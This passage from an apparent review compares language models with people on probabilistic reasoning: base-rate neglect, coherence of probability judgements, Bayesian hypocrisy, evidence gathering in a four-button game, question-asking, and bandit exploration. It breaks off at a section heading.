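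Finally, the studies differ in how many updates a judgement needs. More evidence requires more arithmetic, and a model with a 5% chance of error on each piece would have a 40% chance of at least one error in ten. The format also matters. When Samanta and colleagues gave models the same coin flips either all in one prompt or one per turn in a conversation, the smaller models' estimates sometimes differed visibly between the two. In ProteinWorld, the model gets the original prior and all the results every time, so it can redo the whole calculation, and a mistake after the third experiment need not affect the answer after the fourth. People usually have to update from whatever they believed last, and a model would have to do the same if its prompt contained only its previous posterior and the newest result.

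## Do language models make the errors that people make in judging probabilities?

Two reasoners can get the same score on a probability test but make different errors. One who ignores base rates goes wrong whenever the prior is lopsided, even if the arithmetic is trivial, while a careless calculator who understands Bayes' rule goes wrong when the calculation is long. Psychologists therefore study which errors people make as well as how many, and the same method can show whether a language model shares people's habits of judgement or only their success rate.

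In *Who is More Bayesian*, Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) found that students and GPT-4 scored nearly the same on one task. They reanalysed the choices of 79 students in Wisconsin and gave the same problems to three OpenAI models. Cage A holds four balls marked N and two marked G, and cage B holds three of each. A die roll picks the cage, with odds the participant knows. The experimenter draws six balls, putting each one back, and the participant says which cage they came from. Mu and colleagues measured *efficiency*, the chance of naming the right cage divided by a perfect Bayesian's chance. The students reached 96.5% and GPT-4 reached 96.0%.

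A wrong choice barely lowers efficiency when the two options are almost equally likely to be right. Suppose cage A has a prior of 60% and three of the six balls are N. The posterior for A is then 51%, so a participant who picks B is wrong but only slightly less likely to win than one who picks A.

The models could write out their working, though none of the three had an extended reasoning mode. Mu and colleagues had a newer model, o3-mini, grade 500 of each model's answers:

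| Share of answers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored the prior | 82.4% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Miscalculated the likelihood | 70.0% | 67.8% | 13.6% |
| Got the posterior wrong | 98.4% | 72.0% | 21.8% |
| Chose the wrong cage | 35.2% | 14.2% | 9.2% |

GPT-3.5 shows clear base-rate neglect. On the close problem above, where the balls alone favour B, it nearly always chose B, while the students were divided between the two cages. GPT-4 almost always took the prior into account but then made arithmetic errors, usually too small to change its choice. GPT-4o sometimes made a mistake at the last step. In one answer it gave the posterior for cage A as 2,612,736/4,200,459, about 62%, but chose cage B.

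The students' errors were more consistent than GPT-4's. When Mu and colleagues fitted weights on the prior and the evidence, 44% of the students gave too much weight to the evidence, 24% gave too much to the prior, and 32% balanced the two about correctly. GPT-4 favoured the prior when choosing a cage but favoured the evidence in a similar task that asked for a probability. This inconsistency suggests bad arithmetic more than a bias.

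### What remains of base-rate neglect

Mu and colleagues also tested o1, which reasons at length before answering, and found an efficiency close to 100%. Filbry and colleagues likewise found near-exact updating in reasoning models when the problem supplied all the numbers. Replacing the familiar cages and balls with ponds and fish made no significant difference to any of the three earlier models, though with 100 trials per model the test could have missed a small effect.

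Problems from medicine and science are harder because the model has to identify the prior. Suppose a woman has a 50% chance of carrying a disease gene, each son of a carrier has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and she has three healthy sons. Her chance of being a carrier falls to one in nine, but a person who forgets the sons will still answer 50%. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports near-perfect scores on multiple-choice questions, with no detectable difference between published questions and new ones written by experts. The remaining errors clustered in questions that needed Bayesian reasoning and in those where the science was still changing. On the hardest questions, models from different families chose the same wrong option. Shared training text could explain this, but question writers also tend to base wrong options on common mistakes, so a model that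 errs for a different reason may still choose the same answer as a mistaken person.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) finds something closer to true base-rate neglect in models that reason. The models proposed batches of experiments to find the best candidate, and prior knowledge about the candidates helped them less than it should have. To test whether the models relied on the prior too much or too little, the researchers estimated their beliefs from their written reasoning and chosen experiments, then measured how much those beliefs moved. A belief that goes from 50% to 95% and back to 50% has moved a lot without any overall drop in uncertainty. Averaged over many problems, a well-calibrated Bayesian's beliefs move only as much as uncertainty falls. The models' beliefs moved more than that, mostly at the first step, when the new data overwrote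 most of the prior.

The excess movement could also come from priors that are confident and wrong, since even a perfect Bayesian who starts with such a prior will move a long way when the data arrive. The result is therefore good evidence that models don't cling to their priors, but weaker evidence that they update incorrectly.

Language models also show conservatism, the tendency to update too little on new evidence, at least without extended reasoning. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B updated by about the right amount early in a repeated game and by too little in later rounds. So no single human bias describes language models in general. No single bias described all the Wisconsin students either, but each student had a consistent bias, whereas a model's bias seems to change with the task.

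### Probabilities that do not add up

People's probabilities also conflict with one another, and here the early evidence for a human-like pattern was stronger. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, all now obsolete. The models had to reply with a number alone, so they could not reason first. They judged 24 pairs of events, such as a random day in England being rainy and its being cold. Separate questions asked about each event, both together, either one, and one without the other. Zhu and Griffiths combined the answers in formulas that must equal zero if the probabilities are coherent, including these two:

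P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

This goes further than looking for a Dutch book, because the size and direction of the deviations are also informative. People's judgments give a value near zero on the upper formula, which adds two probabilities and subtracts two. They give a value above zero on the lower formula, which adds two and subtracts one, and the deviation is about twice as large for formulas with two more additions than subtractions. All four models showed the same pattern. The larger model in each family deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

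A pull towards the middle would produce this. In the *Bayesian Sampler*, a theory of human judgement that Zhu and Griffiths favour, a person imagines N instances of a situation, counts those in which the event happens, and tempers the count with a mild prior:

judgement = (count + β) / (N + 2β)

When N is 8 and β is 1, the average judgement for an event with underlying probability θ is 0.8θ + 0.1. Suppose the underlying probabilities in the lower formula are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, which are coherent. The average judgements are then 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, and the formula gives 0.10 instead of zero. Each judgement includes an added 0.1, and these additions cancel only if the formula has as many minus signs as plus signs.

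The theory also predicts that repeated judgements of the same event will vary most near 0.5 and least near 0 and 1. Zhu and Griffiths asked the models each question five times and found roughly this pattern. They suggest that a network trained to predict the next word implicitly infers the process that produced the text, much as the Sampler infers a probability from its imagined instances.

Language models' errors do resemble people's, but the resemblance is weak evidence about the mechanism. In the main rival theory, people have no prior and misread some of the instances they imagine. If they misread one in ten, the average judgement is again 0.8θ + 0.1, and Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their data cannot separate the two theories. They also point out that answering 0.5 to everything would produce similar deviations. The variability is weak evidence too, because numbers confined between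 0 and 1 have little room to vary when their average is near either end. A model might also have learned the pattern by imitating people who state probabilities in its training text.

Some of the incoherence may arise only when the model turns a belief into a number. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) extracted coherent and more accurate probabilities from models' internal representations. The method imposes the rules of probability, so coherence is expected, but the gain in accuracy suggests that the written answers lose information. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared two ways of reading probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B, using the same weights for both. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to 1. Their sum was off by 0.293 when the researchers took the probabilities from the model's first token, and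 by 0.122 when the model wrote them as numbers.

### Newer models on the same rules

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared GPT-5, at its default medium reasoning effort, with 553 Americans. Shortly before the 2020 presidential election, these people had judged the chances of Joe Biden and Donald Trump winning various states and combinations of states. GPT-5 answered the same questions once for each person. The researchers told it to take on that person's age, gender, education and home state, and to answer as if the election result were still unknown.

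| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated "A and B" above at least one of the two events | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Rated "A or B" below at least one of the two events | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Share of "A and B" errors that exceeded both events | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| Average distance of P(A) + P(not A) from 1 | 0.248 | 0.00004 |

GPT-5 made fewer errors than people, and its errors were of a different kind. Suppose Biden's estimated chance of winning is 60% in Michigan and 40% in Ohio, so his chance of winning both can be at most 40%. People quite often put the chance of his winning both above 60%. GPT-5 might put it at 45%, which is higher than the estimate for Ohio but lower than the one for Michigan. It almost never gave a figure higher than both.

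GPT-5 may have produced the near-perfect totals in the last row by subtraction, as in the single-chat forecasts that Filbry and colleagues collected. It could see its last seven answers, and the six questions about single states came first. Imannezhad and colleagues also found that the rates of "and" errors and "or" errors rose and fell together across GPT-5's sessions (a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.03 in people), and suggest that one mechanism produces both. But each session covered one of two sets of states, and the choice of set strongly affected both error rates, while the assigned identity had little effect, so the correlation could largely reflect which states GPT-5 was judging.

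Other recent models seldom break the "and" rule. In English-language tests, *OptimismBench* (2026) found no violations by Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini Flash 3, and violation rates of 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10% for Mistral Large. The same five models did much worse on a less famous rule, that the probability of an outcome should keep moving in one direction as the dose of its cause increases. They broke this rule in 28% to 33% of cases.

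The Linda problem's fame may be part of the explanation, because it tests the "and" rule. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave Jev, a model built to return decisions with probabilities, the original kind of question and an edited version, 500 times each. Jev answered the original correctly every time and the edited version wrongly every time. The test repeated a single pair of questions, so it gives no general error rate, but GPT-3 had failed in the same way on altered vignettes.

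A memorised problem can also lead a model to make the opposite of the human error. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) added to Linda's description that she is active in the feminist movement, then asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the feminist movement. The description now states the answer, so a person who had never heard of Linda would have no trouble with the question. The paper presents the response of o1, a reasoning model, as an example of the original puzzle interfering with the solution.

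### Judging someone who uses a base rate

People sometimes condemn others for a judgement they make themselves. In 2019 the psychologists Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji told participants that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and asked which was more likely to be a doctor. Of the 199 participants, 93% said the two were equally likely. They then rated "Person X", who had said the man was more likely, as unfair, unjust, inaccurate and unintelligent. Other participants were told only that a man and a woman at a hospital were a doctor and a nurse. They used gender as a base rate, and when they learned which of the two had performed surgery, they updated much as Bayes' rule requires. In a final experiment the same people showed both behaviours, which the psychologists called *Bayesian hypocrisy*.

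Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, repeated the experiments with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in more than 5,000 trials. The models answered in a fixed format without extended reasoning. In each conversation of the updating task, the model estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, the new chance after learning that the man (or the woman) had performed surgery, and the percentages of doctors and nurses who perform surgery. Vitali and Banaji computed the correct posterior from the model's own prior and percentages. GPT-4o's median prior that the man was the doctor was 73% and Claude's was 67%. Both models' posteriors were close to the computed ones, about as close as people's were.

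The models reached that result differently from people. In at least 99% of trials, they estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery, while people allowed for a few. That zero makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so the person who operated must be the doctor, whatever the prior. The models were applying a rule that nurses don't operate more than they were weighing evidence, and they didn't always apply it fully. All 210 of Claude's posteriors were 100% when it gave these percentages first, but the median was 95% when it gave them last.

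The main experiment ran both tasks in one conversation, 840 times for each model. The model first estimated which of two airline employees was the pilot, before and after learning that one had spoken to air traffic control. After some unrelated questions, it read about the man and woman who had both performed surgery and rated Person X from 1 to 7 on the same four qualities. The median ratings were 3 to 4 from people, 2 from GPT-4o and 1 from Claude. Claude gave the lowest possible score for fairness and justice every time. In a separate experiment with imaginary money, Claude gave nothing to a Person X who favoured the man and 15 cents to one who said "equally likely". GPT-4o gave 14 cents to the first and 15 cents to the second.

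### Is this an error or a fairness norm?

The models' own estimates partly justify the answers that Vitali and Banaji call contradictory. Suppose that 60% of the men and 30% of the women among a hospital's doctors and nurses are doctors, and that 30% of doctors operate. If 1% of nurses also operate, a man who has operated is a doctor with 98% probability and a woman with 93%, so Person X is right that the man is more likely to be a doctor. But the models had said that no nurses operate. In that case, anyone who has operated is certainly a doctor, so "equally likely" is correct and it is consistent to rate Person X's accuracy low.

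A related objection is that the models may suspect Person X of prejudice. Vitali and Banaji reply that the same model had just judged a man more likely to hold the job. But the models made that judgement most clearly in their priors, before learning what anyone had done. It is consistent to use gender before seeing the evidence and to ignore it once the evidence has settled the matter.

This defence is weaker for the other jobs tested. Many people who are not construction workers have poured concrete, so knowing that someone has done so does not settle their job, and the base rate still matters. Yet both models condemned Person X for construction workers, butchers and firefighters alike. People judged Person X more mildly for these jobs, and their disapproval was not statistically significant for construction workers. A fairness norm against drawing conclusions about individuals from their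 gender would explain the models' ratings better than arithmetic does.

Holding such a norm is not a mistake in probability. The norm gives a reason to call a true statement unfair but no reason to call it inaccurate, so a model that rates a true statement as inaccurate could be making a real error. To show that it is, an experimenter would need the model's figures for the same people Person X is talking about, and would count only the cases where those figures favour the man.

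### What models expect of other people

Language models' predictions also reflect assumptions about how people decide. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict people's choices between gambles in 9,831 problems, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. The models were Llama 3 8B and 70B, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. None had an extended reasoning mode, but in one condition the researchers prompted them to work step by step before answering.

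When GPT-4o worked step by step, its predictions of people's choices correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the option with the higher average payoff. People's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. Without step-by-step working, predictions were noisier and followed neither the rule nor people's choices closely, and GPT-4 Turbo seemed to ignore the stated probabilities in some problems. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what people do.

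"Rational" here has the narrow meaning of maximising the average payoff. Someone who prefers a certain $5 to a 51% chance of $10 may dislike risk without having misunderstood anything. The format also exaggerates the contrast, because the models gave one definite answer per problem when working step by step, while the human data were the percentages of people choosing each option. GPT-4 Turbo's predictions correlated more strongly with people's choices when it worked step by step, but they also had a higher average squared error, as one would expect from all-or-nothing answers.

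In the second task, the model had to reason in the opposite direction, from choices to preferences. It saw pairs of choices that someone had made between bundles of sweets, and judged which choice was better evidence that the person liked a particular sweet, X. Taking X alone over a bundle of two other sweets is strong evidence, while taking X when nothing else is on offer is no evidence at all. The standard account assumes that people usually pick what they value most, with some noise (the softmax rule from bandit tasks), and uses Bayes' rule to infer their values from their choices.

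When GPT-4o worked step by step, its ranking of 47 such choices had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking, compared with 0.65 without the working. When the items were electric shocks instead of sweets, so that taking one over two reveals little, the correlation with working was 0.87. For the sweets, people's rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with those of an observer who assumes that others choose rationally.

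People also overestimate how consistent others are, so a model that does the same will seem human to them but predict their behaviour badly. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict others' choices between gambles, so they could not check whether people overestimate rationality in that task as much as the models did. They cite earlier work in which people expected others to be closer to risk-neutral than they were themselves, an error in the same direction.

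Newer models still have trouble predicting how people react to evidence. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash started from real participants' opinions and simulated how those opinions would change. The wording of the topic affected how far the simulated opinions on universal basic income moved, but had no significant effect on how far real people's opinions moved.

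## Are language models better at using evidence or at gathering it?

In most of the tasks described so far, the experimenter chose the evidence. The Wisconsin students saw six balls and only had to judge which cage they came from. A doctor also has to decide which tests to order, and can reach a wrong diagnosis by ordering the wrong tests or by misreading the right ones. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separately measured how well people and 28 language models gather evidence and how well they use it. On average, models with extended reasoning were better than people at using evidence and worse at gathering it.

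### The four-button game

The game has four buttons, A to D, and each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the other three show it 50% of the time. The player gets between 2 and 15 presses and then names the button that favours red. In each round the program blocks up to three buttons at random. Only the final answer earns or loses points, so the only reason to press a button is to learn about it. In a bandit task, every choice also counts towards the score.

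Each button starts with a probability of 0.25. If the player presses A and sees red, Bayes' rule gives

posterior for A = (0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.225 / 0.6 = 0.375

A second red from A raises this probability to 0.52. A green on the third press would lower it to 0.18, below its starting value, because a red multiplies a button's odds by only 1.8 (0.9/0.5), while a green divides them by 5 (0.5/0.1).

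The best strategy is to always press the most probable button available, and to name the most probable one at the end. A small case shows why this works, even though it may look like a failure to explore. Suppose A has shown red once and one press remains. Naming A immediately would be right 37.5% of the time. Pressing B first leaves that chance at 37.5%, because a red from B would only make B as probable as A. Pressing A again raises the chance to 44.2%, because the player can switch if A shows green.

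Guiomar and colleagues confirmed by exact calculation that no strategy does better than this one at any length of game. A player who follows it succeeds in 41.7% of games with two presses, 83.4% of games with fifteen, and 67.8% of games on average.

### Sampling loss and inference loss

To separate the two abilities, the researchers gave each player's presses and their results to a program that named the most probable button. The program makes no mistakes in weighing evidence, so its success rate depends only on how useful the player's presses were. *Sampling loss* is the optimal success rate minus the program's, and *inference loss* is the program's success rate minus the player's.

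Forty-six people each completed 100 games in an hour-long competition. They succeeded in about 61% of games, and individual rates ranged from 37% to 77%. The program would have succeeded in 66.5% if it had chosen the final answers based on the same presses. People therefore lost 1.5 percentage points through their choice of presses and 5.8 through their final answers.

Eight of the models had an adjustable reasoning effort, and the researchers ran them at a low and a high setting. High effort is extended reasoning. These are the losses, in percentage points, for people and four of the eight models:

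| | Sampling loss | Inference loss |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 7.3 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 7.9 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, low effort | 7.4 | 22.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, high effort | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Grok 3 mini, low effort | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Grok 3 mini, high effort | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| *Average of all eight, high effort* | 5.1 | 2.9 |

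The other four were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS 120B, GPT-OSS 20B and GLM-4.5. All 28 models had a higher sampling loss than people at every setting, although the difference was not statistically significant for Gemini 2.5 Pro at high effort (2.8 points). Grok 3 mini is an exception to the general effect of reasoning because it already used evidence well at low effort. Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote at most 500 tokens of working, also had a lower inference loss than people, at 3.0 points.

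High effort reduced average inference loss by 10.9 points, or about four fifths, but average sampling loss by only 3.0 points, or just over a third. The proportions are a fairer comparison than the points, because a player has less to lose by pressing the wrong buttons. GPT-5 at low effort pressed buttons almost without regard to the evidence and lost only 7.3 points by doing so, while a player who ignores the evidence in the final answer can lose around 40.

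The remaining 20 models either wrote brief working, as Claude Sonnet 4 did, or had to answer with a single token. Those limited to one token gained only about three points on average between the shortest games and the longest, so they used little of the extra evidence. The eight reasoning models gained 40 points at high effort, close to the optimal player's 42.

The single-token group included two versions of Centaur, the model trained further on people's choices. Both performed near chance, no better than comparable Llama models. Training on human choices evidently did not give Centaur the human strategy for this game. But having to answer in one token may explain much of the failure, since most other models with that restriction also did badly.

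### Is the gap in sampling real?

The screen prevented people from pressing blocked buttons, but the models played in text and sometimes chose one, wasting the press. This could inflate the models' sampling loss. Guiomar and colleagues therefore compared low and high effort again after excluding games with invalid presses, and reasoning still helped inference more than sampling (10.4 points against 3.9). When they looked only at valid presses, people followed the optimal rule more closely than the models did, especially when the most probable button was blocked and they had to choose the next best.

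The models also wrote no less reasoning before a press than before the final answer. At high effort, GPT-OSS 20B wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens before each press and 2,000 to 5,000 before the final answer.

The game may reward an unusual strategy. Trying every option evenly is sensible in many situations, and a model that had learned to do so would do badly here. Still, pressing the leading button is a fairly robust rule. In calculations for related games with three or four buttons, different odds and different amounts of blocking, it was never more than 0.23 points below the optimum. But the players faced only one version of the game, so nobody knows whether the models' disadvantage would persist in the others. All eight reasoning models also date from 2025.

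### What extended reasoning changes

A loss shows how much a player's choices cost but not what the player was doing wrong. To investigate that, Guiomar and colleagues fitted a cognitive model to each player's choices. It starts from the Bayesian posterior and adds several ways of departing from it. GPT-5's fitted values show the typical effect of reasoning:

| | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, high effort | People | Optimal player |
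|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (0 is perfect) | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness of the final choice | 0.67 | 2.06 | 1.71 | 10.5 |
| Sharpness of sampling | 0.15 | 0.63 | 1.74 | 3.76 |
| Inertia | 1.45 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| Bias towards A when sampling (0.25 is none) | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

*Memory* describes how much weight the player gives to early and late results. A positive value means older results count for less. At the human value of 0.08, a result from five rounds ago counts for about two thirds as much as the latest one. A negative value means earlier results count for more. GPT-OSS 20B had a value of −2.3 at low effort, so its second result counted for a tenth as much as its first, and its third for a hundredth. At high effort it weighted all results almost equally (−0.05).

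In one of the published games, fifteen presses produced five reds and two greens from C, three reds and one green from A, and one of each from B and from D. The posterior is 44% for A and 29% for C. At low effort, GPT-OSS 20B answered C and gave a reason that describes only the first two rounds: "We saw C twice both RED. So C likely biased". At high effort, it tallied all fifteen results and correctly answered A.

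In the longer working, however, the model compared the proportions of red, 75% for A and 71% for C, and chose the higher one instead of using Bayes' rule. This shortcut works here, but it would favour a button with one red in one press over a button with nine reds in ten, although the second is 22 times as probable. Near-optimal answers in this game are therefore weak evidence that a model is computing posteriors.

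The *sharpness of the final choice* works like the inverse temperature in a bandit task. At a value of 1, a player with perfect memory and no bias would name each button with a probability equal to its posterior. At higher values, the player would name the most probable button more often. If A has shown two reds and nothing else has happened, its posterior is 52%. The player would then name A 42% of the time at GPT-5's low-effort value, 71% at the human value, and 79% at GPT-5's high-effort value. Differences in this parameter accounted for 63% of the variation in inference loss across all models and settings.

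Sampling has its own sharpness, which grows during a game as evidence accumulates. Reasoning raised it for most of the eight models, but all eight stayed below half the human value. This partly explains their higher sampling loss. Across all the models, memory accounted for 27% of the variation in sampling loss and the sharpness of sampling for 8%. Bad memory also leads to bad button presses, because a player who misremembers the evidence doesn't know which button is in the lead.

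*Inertia* is a tendency to press the same button again regardless of what it showed. At low effort, GPT-5's inertia multiplied the odds of a repeat by about four, and at high effort it had almost disappeared. The fitted values need some caution, because the optimal player also appears to have inertia (0.65) although it chooses purely by probability. It often presses the same button twice because that button is still the most probable choice, and the cognitive model's estimate of inertia evidently includes some of those repeats.

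Reasoning only partly corrected *response bias*, a preference for certain letters. When sampling, GPT-5 mini favoured A and avoided D. Its weight on A fell from 0.59 at low effort to 0.36 at high effort, while its weight on D rose from 0.02 to 0.13. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest sampling loss of any model at high effort, but its weight on A was 0.51, twice what it should be.

Games simulated from the fitted equations had inference losses that closely matched the real ones (a correlation of 0.95) and sampling losses that matched less well (0.75). The explanation of how models weigh evidence is therefore better supported than the explanation of how they gather it.

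### Looking inside GPT-OSS 20B

The cognitive model predicts how a player's leaning should change from round to round, so Guiomar and colleagues looked for the same changes inside GPT-OSS 20B, which they chose because its weights are public. They recorded the model's *activations*, the numbers passing through its 24 layers, in 50 games at each effort level. For each round, they averaged the activations over the last five tokens of the model's reasoning.

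They then trained probes, simple linear formulas that predict the model's choice from its activations. The probes predicted choices well at the effort level they were trained on (R² above 0.8, where 1 is perfect) but failed at the other.

They then examined one game in which the evidence favours C until about round 11 and then favours A. For each button, they averaged the activations from rounds when the model chose it, then measured how close the activations in each round of this game were to each average. At high effort, the activations started near the average for C, moved away in round 12, passed briefly near the average for B and settled near the average for A from round 14. At low effort, the activations stayed near the average for C to the end. The fitted memory had predicted both patterns.

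This evidence is correlational, as Guiomar and colleagues acknowledge, because they did not alter the activations to see whether the choice changed. The detailed comparison also covers only one game and one model. It used activations from the last few tokens of the working, which often contain the answer itself, as in "Return C", and from the first layer, which is close to the incoming text. The activations may therefore partly reflect a letter the model had just written. The probes' failure to transfer between effort levels is some evidence against this, but short and long workings also tend to end in different words, which could cause the same failure.

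### When a model writes its own questions

Pressing a button is a very limited way to gather evidence. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model decide what to ask and when it knows enough to answer. Suppose a model has to identify a swimming animal that could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. It asks whether the animal has gills, learns that it doesn't, and answers "dolphin". The answer may be right, but the penguin and the turtle were still possible. Huang and colleagues separately score whether the information gathered leaves only one possible answer, which they call *final sufficiency*.

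The tests covered more than 5,000 problems from logic, mathematics, biology, medicine and general knowledge, and used models that can reason before answering, including GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-OSS 20B. In the logic problems, the models answered correctly when they were given all the missing facts, but when they had to ask for the facts themselves, they often stopped too early. When two facts were missing, the models underestimated how many were missing about four times as often as they overestimated it, and telling them the true number helped only a little. The button game cannot reveal this weakness because it fixes the number of presses.

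Using the answers was a separate difficulty in the game of Twenty Questions. When Huang and colleagues gave several models the same finished dialogue, some identified the object more often than others. In the medical problems, models that asked for everything they needed but in the wrong order gave fewer correct final answers.

Models without extended reasoning may gain little from asking better questions. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, had models play a version of Battleship in which the player can ask yes-or-no questions about the hidden ships before shooting. For Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o, which do not reason at length, 18.5% and 14.6% of questions had answers the model could already have worked out. When a program chose the most informative of several questions the model proposed, these useless questions almost disappeared, but the models' shooting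 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by less than 0.03. When the program also chose the shots and decided when to ask, Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76, so its main problem had been turning answers into good shots.

GPT-5, a reasoning model, scored 0.72 without help and matched or exceeded the average of the 42 human players. It rarely asked a useless question, and the program's questions and shots did not significantly improve its play. So GPT-5's high sampling loss in the button game does not mean it gathers evidence badly in every task.

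There is also evidence that reasoning can greatly improve the questions models ask. In *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026), models had to identify one of 40 cities by asking yes-or-no questions. Each bit of information gained halves the number of possible cities. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B gained 0.41 bits per question instead of 0.17 and found the city in 94% of games instead of 8%. The difference was similar between the separate reasoning and non-reasoning versions of the larger Qwen3-30B.

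In those games the model had to work out from the earlier answers which cities were still possible. When the prompt listed the remaining cities, the advantage of the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B shrank, with 0.78 bits against 0.70 without reasoning. For this model, much of the improvement in asking seems to have come from better use of earlier answers. Reasoning still helped Qwen3-8B considerably when it had the list (0.65 bits against 0.42), so better use of earlier answers does not explain all of the improvement.

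Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, compared models with people on a task closer to a scientific experiment. Some of four objects can switch on a machine, either singly or only when all of those objects are present. The player tests combinations and then names the objects and the rule. Under the harder rule, where all of those objects must be present, GPT-5 was completely right in 22 of 24 games, compared with 34 of 51 people. The other five models did worse, ranging from 15 of 24 for GPT-5 mini down to 1 of 24 for DeepSeek Chat, the version of DeepSeek that does not reason at length. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that the six best people searched more efficiently than any model. But those people were selected for their success, and it is fairer to compare GPT-5's average over all its games with the average person's.

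The human part of this experiment also makes it harder to separate gathering evidence from using it. Each person who chose tests had a partner who saw the same tests and results without choosing them. Under the harder rule, 69% of the choosers identified the right objects, compared with 45% of the observers. A program given either person's evidence would do equally well, so the method of Guiomar and colleagues would count the whole difference as inference loss, even though it arose from who had chosen the evidence. People seem to understand test results better when they designed the tests themselves to answer their own questions. Samiei and colleagues report that models did not consistently benefit in this way.

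## How do language models explore when their choices earn rewards?

In Guiomar and colleagues' button game, players could use every press to gather information. In a bandit task, trying an unfamiliar machine may mean fewer points now but better choices later, so the player has to decide how many points to give up for information.

### Regret and two kinds of exploration

Researchers measure how well a player handles this trade-off by regret, the shortfall from the best option's average payoff, added up over the game.

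Suppose one machine gives a point 80% of the time and another 20%. Each choice of the worse machine adds 0.6 to the regret. Over 100 rounds, a player who alternates between the two ends with a regret of 30, while one who tries the worse machine five times and then always chooses the better one ends with 3. If a player keeps choosing the worse machine, regret rises by 0.6 every round.

People use both random and directed exploration. Random exploration, the noise that comes with a low inverse temperature, chooses two equally unpromising machines equally often, even if one has failed for fifty rounds and the other has failed only twice. Directed exploration wastes fewer tries because it favours the machine the player knows less about.

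Researchers usually compare language models with two algorithms that keep regret low in long games with fixed payoffs. Suppose machine A has won eight of ten tries and machine B has won one of two.

*Thompson sampling* keeps a posterior for each machine's payout rate, draws one random value from each posterior, and plays the machine with the higher draw. If it started with a prior that made all payout rates equally likely, it would now play B 18% of the time. If B had won ten of 20 tries, its win rate would be the same but less uncertain, and Thompson sampling would play it only 7% of the time.

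The *upper confidence bound* algorithm, or UCB, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each machine's average and plays the machine with the highest total. In a common version the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of tries so far on all machines and n is the number on this one. A scores 0.80 + 0.70 = 1.50 and B scores 0.50 + 1.58 = 2.08, so UCB plays B. If B had won ten of 20 tries, A would score 1.62 and B 1.08, so UCB would play A. UCB's exploration is purely directed, with no randomness.

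### GPT-4 often abandoned the best option

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B with these algorithms. All three models are now obsolete, and none had an extended reasoning mode. In the main task, one of five buttons gave a point 60% of the time, and each of the other four gave a point 40% of the time. The researchers varied whether the prompt hinted at the need to explore, whether it summarised the history or listed it round by round, and whether it allowed step-by-step working.

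The typical failure was to abandon the best button permanently. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 never pressed it in the second half of the game in five out of ten 100-round games. The same happened in only 1% to 2% of games with UCB and Thompson sampling, and in 48% with a *greedy* algorithm, which always takes the option with the best average so far. When the prompt asked GPT-4 for a probability for each button instead of a single choice, it made the opposite mistake and kept pressing all the buttons about equally.

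Only GPT-4 explored adequately, and only when it had a hint to explore, worked step by step, and received a summary of the number of presses and average payoff for each button. In 40 games of 200 rounds, it abandoned the best button in 3% of games, compared with 12% when it received a raw list instead of the summary. The difference is only about four games, but it suggests that GPT-4 struggled partly because it had trouble keeping track of the results.

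Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, found that GPT-4 kept up with the standard algorithms when the payout rates of two machines differed by at least 0.4, but struggled when they differed by 0.2. The older models they tested did better when prompted to find out which machine was best than when prompted to pull the best one.

### An early preference that hardens

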